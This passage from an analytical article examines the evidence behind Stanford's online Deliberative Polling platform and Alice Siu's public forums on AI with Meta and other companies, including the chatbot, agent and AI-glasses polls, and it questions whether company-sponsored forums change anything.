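Random assignment makes this evidence much stronger than a comparison between separate events. The two settings did differ slightly in how far opinions moved, though, and with a little over 200 people in each, the trial could easily have missed a modest advantage for one of them. Stanford was also a partner in the project. Nesta, a British innovation charity, compared 18 in-person workshops with 18 online ones in 2025 and likewise found no evidence that meeting in person was better. That finding supports online discussion in general but doesn't show whether automated moderation works.

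In a randomised trial in Nepal, 268 people used the platform to discuss agricultural policy under harder conditions. They used audio only, and the final stage of the session worked differently. Gelauff and colleagues say that the Finnish findings "mostly hold" there. This is the developers' own assessment, and Gelauff also co-wrote the report on the Nepal trial.

For most purposes this is enough to justify using the software. In Finland it cost much less than the other formats, and letting many more people take part may be worth a small loss in quality. It is less clear that online discussion has the lasting effects claimed for Dallas. At a seminar in January 2025, Siu presented results from online polls with 12 hours of discussion. Johnson reports in *Can Deliberation Revitalize Democracy?* that before the event, 31% of participants agreed that their opponents "have good reasons" but that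 their own side had better ones. This rose to 33% just after the event and 41.7% three months later.

Siu counts this as a lasting effect. But nearly all of the increase came after the discussions ended, which is odd if the discussions caused it. Johnson mentions a control group but gives no figures for it, so the cause is unclear.

### Scale and drawbacks

More than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025. Gelauff and colleagues list 54 events with at least 100 participants, although some were classroom exercises and not representative polls. One of the earlier large events was in Chile in March 2021, as the country prepared to elect a convention to write a new constitution. The 564 participants discussed the constitution in Spanish in 45 rooms over five sessions. Siu co-wrote the final report.

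Online attendance can also be patchy, as the Chilean poll shows. The sessions totalled 7.5 hours, but participants spent an average of 4.8 hours in the rooms. Some groups may have finished early, but people also skip sessions or leave. Signing up from home takes little commitment, and organisers struggle to predict who will appear, so the software now assigns people to rooms as they arrive. Latecomers often end up in the same few rooms, so the groups are not quite random.

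People who meet online also go without coffee breaks and shared meals, and Gelauff and colleagues admit they have not been able to reproduce the friendships that form there. This could matter a great deal for polarisation, because the theory behind the Dallas project was that contact reduces hostility. Participants there stayed in the same small group all weekend and got to know one another. Finland's online participants also became less polarised, so breaks and meals cannot be essential, but they may still make the effect larger or help it last.

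An online poll is easier to take part in than an in-person one for carers and people who cannot travel, but harder for people without a good connection, a quiet room or much experience with computers. Organisers can pay for internet access or childcare and offer training. They can also use the first survey to check whether older or poorer people dropped out more often, but weighting the answers afterwards would not add the arguments those people might have made in the discussion.

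## Public forums on AI and Siu's case for them

Moving online let the lab poll people in many countries at once, and Meta has used this on the largest scale. In December 2022, the company and the lab held a Community Forum on bullying and harassment in the shared virtual worlds known as the metaverse. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. The lab's other technology polls include one connected with the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy. Since 2023, most of this work has been about AI.

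### Meta's forums on chatbots and agents

In October 2023, Meta and the lab asked people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States what principles should guide AI chatbots. Siu was one of nine contributors to the results report and its corresponding author. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues explain in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) that Meta chose the four countries and an advisory committee vetted the briefing materials. The 38 proposals covered topics such as privacy, offensive jokes and romantic relationships with chatbots.

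The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept the remaining 1,502 as a control group. This group is a better comparison than the general public because its members had also shown interest. But only 39% of the people invited completed the process, compared with 74% of the control group, so the two groups may still have differed.

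Chang and colleagues' claim that their weighted results apply to the general population of each country is doubtful. YouGov's panels consist of volunteers, and about 60% of participants had used ChatGPT or something similar less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Weighting by age, gender and education does not correct for an unusual interest in technology.

Participants mainly wanted to know what a chatbot was doing with their data. Among the Americans, support for letting chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them fell from 43.7% before deliberation to 34.0% after. Support for letting chatbots use those conversations if users knew and could delete their history rose from 67.3% to 78.0%. The share of Americans who wanted a chatbot to disclose that it was a bot in every response fell from 33.6% to 19%, while support grew for occasional reminders and for a single notice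 at registration. These views were about the chatbots of October 2023, and people who have since used much more capable systems may think differently.

A year later, in October 2024, participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that they supported agents that remember earlier conversations, respond to emotional cues and adapt to local culture. Most participants already thought that AI had a positive impact on their lives, and the share rose afterwards, from 77.2% to 88.7% in Nigeria but only from 62.7% to 63.8% in South Africa.

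As with the 2021 student poll, Gelauff and colleagues' participant numbers differ from those in the lab's reports because Gelauff and colleagues include people who did not complete both surveys.

| Forum | Announcement or results report | Assigned to a room |
|---|---|---|
| Metaverse, December 2022 | more than 6,300 | 7,863 |
| Chatbots, October 2023 | 1,545 | 1,602 |
| AI agents, October 2024 | roughly 1,000 | 911 |
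| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | 503 | 535 |
| AI wearables, November 2025 | 550 (announcement), 580 (reports) | 600 |

The figure of "roughly 1,000" for 2024 is probably a generous rounding, because fewer people than that took part in the discussions.

### The Industry-Wide Forum

The November 2025 forum was the first to involve several companies. Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal joined first, followed by DoorDash and Microsoft. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, discussed what AI agents should be allowed to do. They had two small-group sessions, scheduled to last 2.5 hours in total. People assigned to a room spent an average of about 1.7 hours there, far less than the long weekend in Dallas.

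Several outside organisations checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* names the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into AI, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Academics from Ashoka University and the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur also took part. Some of these reviewers then answered participants' questions as experts.

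Participants were happy for agents to do repetitive or low-risk tasks, but were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They became more open to risky uses when the proposals included privacy safeguards or gave users control, for instance by having the agent ask for approval before completing an action.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants "consistently prioritized being informed when interacting with an AI agent". In both countries, they also preferred agents that adapt to the user's culture over standardised ones, but they wanted the agent to ask about the user's norms rather than infer them from location or language, which could easily produce stereotypes.

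Neither account gives percentages or results for a control group, so readers cannot tell how large the majorities were or whether the discussions changed anyone's mind. The finding on approval is also of limited use to a designer. Most people will accept a risky product more readily if it comes with a safeguard, but a company would need to know how much inconvenience they would accept for the extra safety. An agent that asks permission at every step saves little time, and its user may start approving requests without reading them.

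Siu said that another forum later in 2026 would include more companies and cover a wider range of topics. The lab's page for its July 2026 symposium, *Understanding AI Adoption*, lists only the 2025 forum. It is unclear whether the 2026 forum has taken place since.

### AI glasses in the United States and India

Meta and the lab held a separate forum that November on AI wearables, mainly glasses that can record and interpret what is around the wearer. Meta sells such glasses. The lab published the results in 2026, and its announcement, *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*, emphasises a difference between the countries over who should make the rules. The full reports, which cover 319 Americans and 261 Indians, give the share who supported each answer before and after deliberation:

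| Who should decide how people use AI glasses in public? | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, following social norms | 59.2%, then 67.9% | 73.3%, then 71.4% |
| Governments | 31.6%, then 38.9% | 64.9%, then 74.1% |
| Companies | 22.7%, then 23.9% | 57.6%, then 53.3% |
| The AI assistant on the glasses | 21.5%, then 19.6% | 62.4%, then 50.0% |
| Nobody (there should be no rules) | 35.8%, then 24.3% | 42.2%, then 37.0% |

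Participants rated each option separately, so one person could support several. Indians supported all five more than Americans did, including the incompatible ideas that governments should decide and that there should be no rules. Some of the gap may therefore arise because Indians were more inclined to agree with any survey proposal. How each group ranked the options is better evidence of a real difference. After deliberating, Indians put governments slightly ahead of individuals, while Americans put governments almost 30 points behind.

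American support for government rules rose by 7.3 points, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the share with no opinion fell by 7.4 points and the average rating on the scale from 0 to 10 rose only from 4.05 to 4.25. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab found that the change in the average was not statistically significant. In India, the average rose from 6.5 to 7.0, which was statistically significant.

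The Indian results are also hard to extend to the whole country. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab calls the sample representative of India's general population, but 62% of the participants were men, 45% were graduates and only 18% lived in rural areas, where most Indians live. The American sample was much more balanced. Both polls had a control group, but the American report uses it only to compare opinions before the event and does not subtract any later change in that group's opinions.

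Both reports say the platform nudged participants to speak. However, Gelauff and colleagues have disclosed that a fault stopped these prompts from appearing between February 2025 and February 2026, even though the software logged them as shown. Both November 2025 forums took place in that period, so quiet participants had the speaking queue but not the private encouragement the lab describes.

### Two polls without a company sponsor

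Governments can also use the lab's method without a company's involvement. In March 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held an online deliberation on using AI to improve information integrity, meaning the reliability of what people read and see online. According to Gelauff and colleagues, 468 people took part in 60 rooms. The ministry also published its own report. A ministry can turn the results into rules that apply to every company, including those that would never voluntarily join a forum.

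Siu also helped study governments' own use of AI. With Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, she co-wrote *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (2024), a paper on an experiment in Norway. Participants discussed using AI to decide where to settle refugees, whom to place in a welfare-to-work programme and whether to release prisoners on parole. They became more supportive overall after learning about these uses. The Research Council of Norway funded the project (NORCE, *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*).

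Participants in Meta's forums viewed AI more favourably after deliberating in all nine countries polled in 2023 and 2024. Siu said of the 2023 forum that the change "underscores the value of informed discussion in shaping public opinion", according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. Because Meta sells AI, a critic might suspect that the briefing materials had worked as advertising. But support for AI also rose in the publicly funded Norwegian experiment on parole and refugees, so corporate sponsorship is not needed to explain the pattern.

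This does not show that the more favourable view is correct. Both sets of organisers gave people concrete information about what AI could do, and concrete benefits may be easier to picture than harms that have not happened yet.

### "Let the Public Govern AI"

Siu made her case in *Let the Public Govern AI*, an essay published on the website Tech Policy Press in September 2025, two months before the Industry-Wide Forum. The essay begins with news reports about Meta's internal guidelines for AI behaviour. Siu objects that small groups of employees write such rules in private, although the rules affect millions of people. The public often finds out only when a journalist exposes a failure.

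Siu accepts that individual users may struggle with the technical details. But she argues that a varied group of people who have learned about and discussed an issue can raise questions that a company's own staff miss. She also thinks good intentions are not enough, because competition and speed push users' preferences aside. She therefore thinks companies should seek public input while still developing a product.

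In the essay, Siu discusses her own partners. She praises Meta's forums and a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 people to help draft principles for AI, but says that "voluntary experiments aren't enough". She wants policymakers to create institutions that encourage companies to consult the public. She is editing a book on the same subject, with the preliminary title *Democratizing Tech Governance: Empowering the Public's Voice Through Deliberative Democracy*.

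Some of Siu's figures are careless, though the errors don't affect her argument. She writes that two forums on chatbots and agents brought together 1,500 people from six countries, but the chatbot forum alone had 1,545 people, and the two together covered nine countries. She also says she has organised "hundreds" of Deliberative Polls. The lab's own total is a little over 150, though she may be counting classroom exercises.

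The evidence for Siu's claim that deliberation makes people better informed is mixed. In the American wearables poll, the share of participants who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) rose from 51.2% to 78.7%. The share who could define a hallucination (a confident false answer from a language model) rose from 38.4% to 55.0%. But only 13.4% knew what kind of data language models use, almost the same as before. So few people got this question right that it may have been confusing. Even so, the forum asked participants to consider sharing their data in return for better AI, and that trade is hard to weigh without knowing what the data is for.

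However, people can have sound opinions on some questions about AI without understanding training data. Whether a stranger's glasses should record them in a café, for example, is a question about privacy and manners, and the participants' opinions on such questions deserve as much weight as an engineer's.

### Who sets the questions, and who must act

In *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, Malkin and Alnemr (2024) examine the purpose, design and outcomes of projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Siu's forums with companies do well on design but much less well on purpose and outcomes.

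The companies strongly influence what participants discuss. When the lab launched the Industry-Wide Forum, it said the forum would cover questions "the AI industry is considering". Meta's guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them, which both presuppose that people should use them. The American report on wearables has proposals on who should control AI glasses but none on whether companies should sell them at all. Outside experts can make the arguments for and against each proposal fair, but that does not add missing proposals to the agenda.

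The objection about money is harder to assess. Meta organised its own forums with the lab, while the lab's two announcements of the Industry-Wide Forum do not say who paid for it. Meta also supports a group of independent researchers who are to evaluate the data from its forums. None of this means that the results are false, and participants have rejected things that a company seeking data might like. In the wearables poll, American opposition to glasses that automatically determine when to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%, a result that a sponsor wanting only flattering answers would not have published.

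The most serious problem is that a company can ignore the answers. The launch announcement promised companies better "product market fit" (products that customers want) and more trust and legitimacy. A company can get all of these from a forum without giving up control over any decision. In Zeguo, by contrast, officials had committed in advance to follow the result.

When Meta released the 2024 results, it made a smaller promise, to publish more about how it uses them, and the lab said it would call past participants to explain Meta's response. Yet Meta's page on the Industry-Wide Forum, updated in March 2026, names no product or policy that changed as a result. Meta's *Governance Innovation*, updated the same week, says the forums "place more control in the hands of users" but gives no example. The lab's announcements do not identify any change either.

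Some changes may have happened without publicity. Even if Meta announced one, it would be hard to attribute it to the forum. Participants wanted agents that remember conversations and let users manage that memory, which a company might well have built anyway. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said that the Industry-Wide Forum's findings "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". That may be true, but it suggests that participants supported what Cohere was already doing. It would be better evidence of influence if a company dropped a profitable feature or added a costly safeguard because participants had asked for it.

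Siu could fairly reply that consulting people is better than leaving everything to employees, and that she never claimed voluntary forums were sufficient. An industry-wide forum also has an advantage over one company's poll, because a company that adopts a costly safeguard alone may lose customers to rivals, whereas six companies that hear the same answer could adopt the safeguard together. The lab hopes the forums will lead to such industry standards. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not take part in the 2025 forum, so even a standard that all six adopted would leave out some of the largest AI developers.

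In the essay, Siu asks for incentives but does not say what policymakers should require, including who would choose the questions and what a company would have to do for the public after hearing the answers. A modest rule would let an independent body add proposals to the agenda. It would also require companies to respond publicly to each result and explain any decision not to follow it. Companies would still make the final decision, but outsiders could see whether a forum had changed it.
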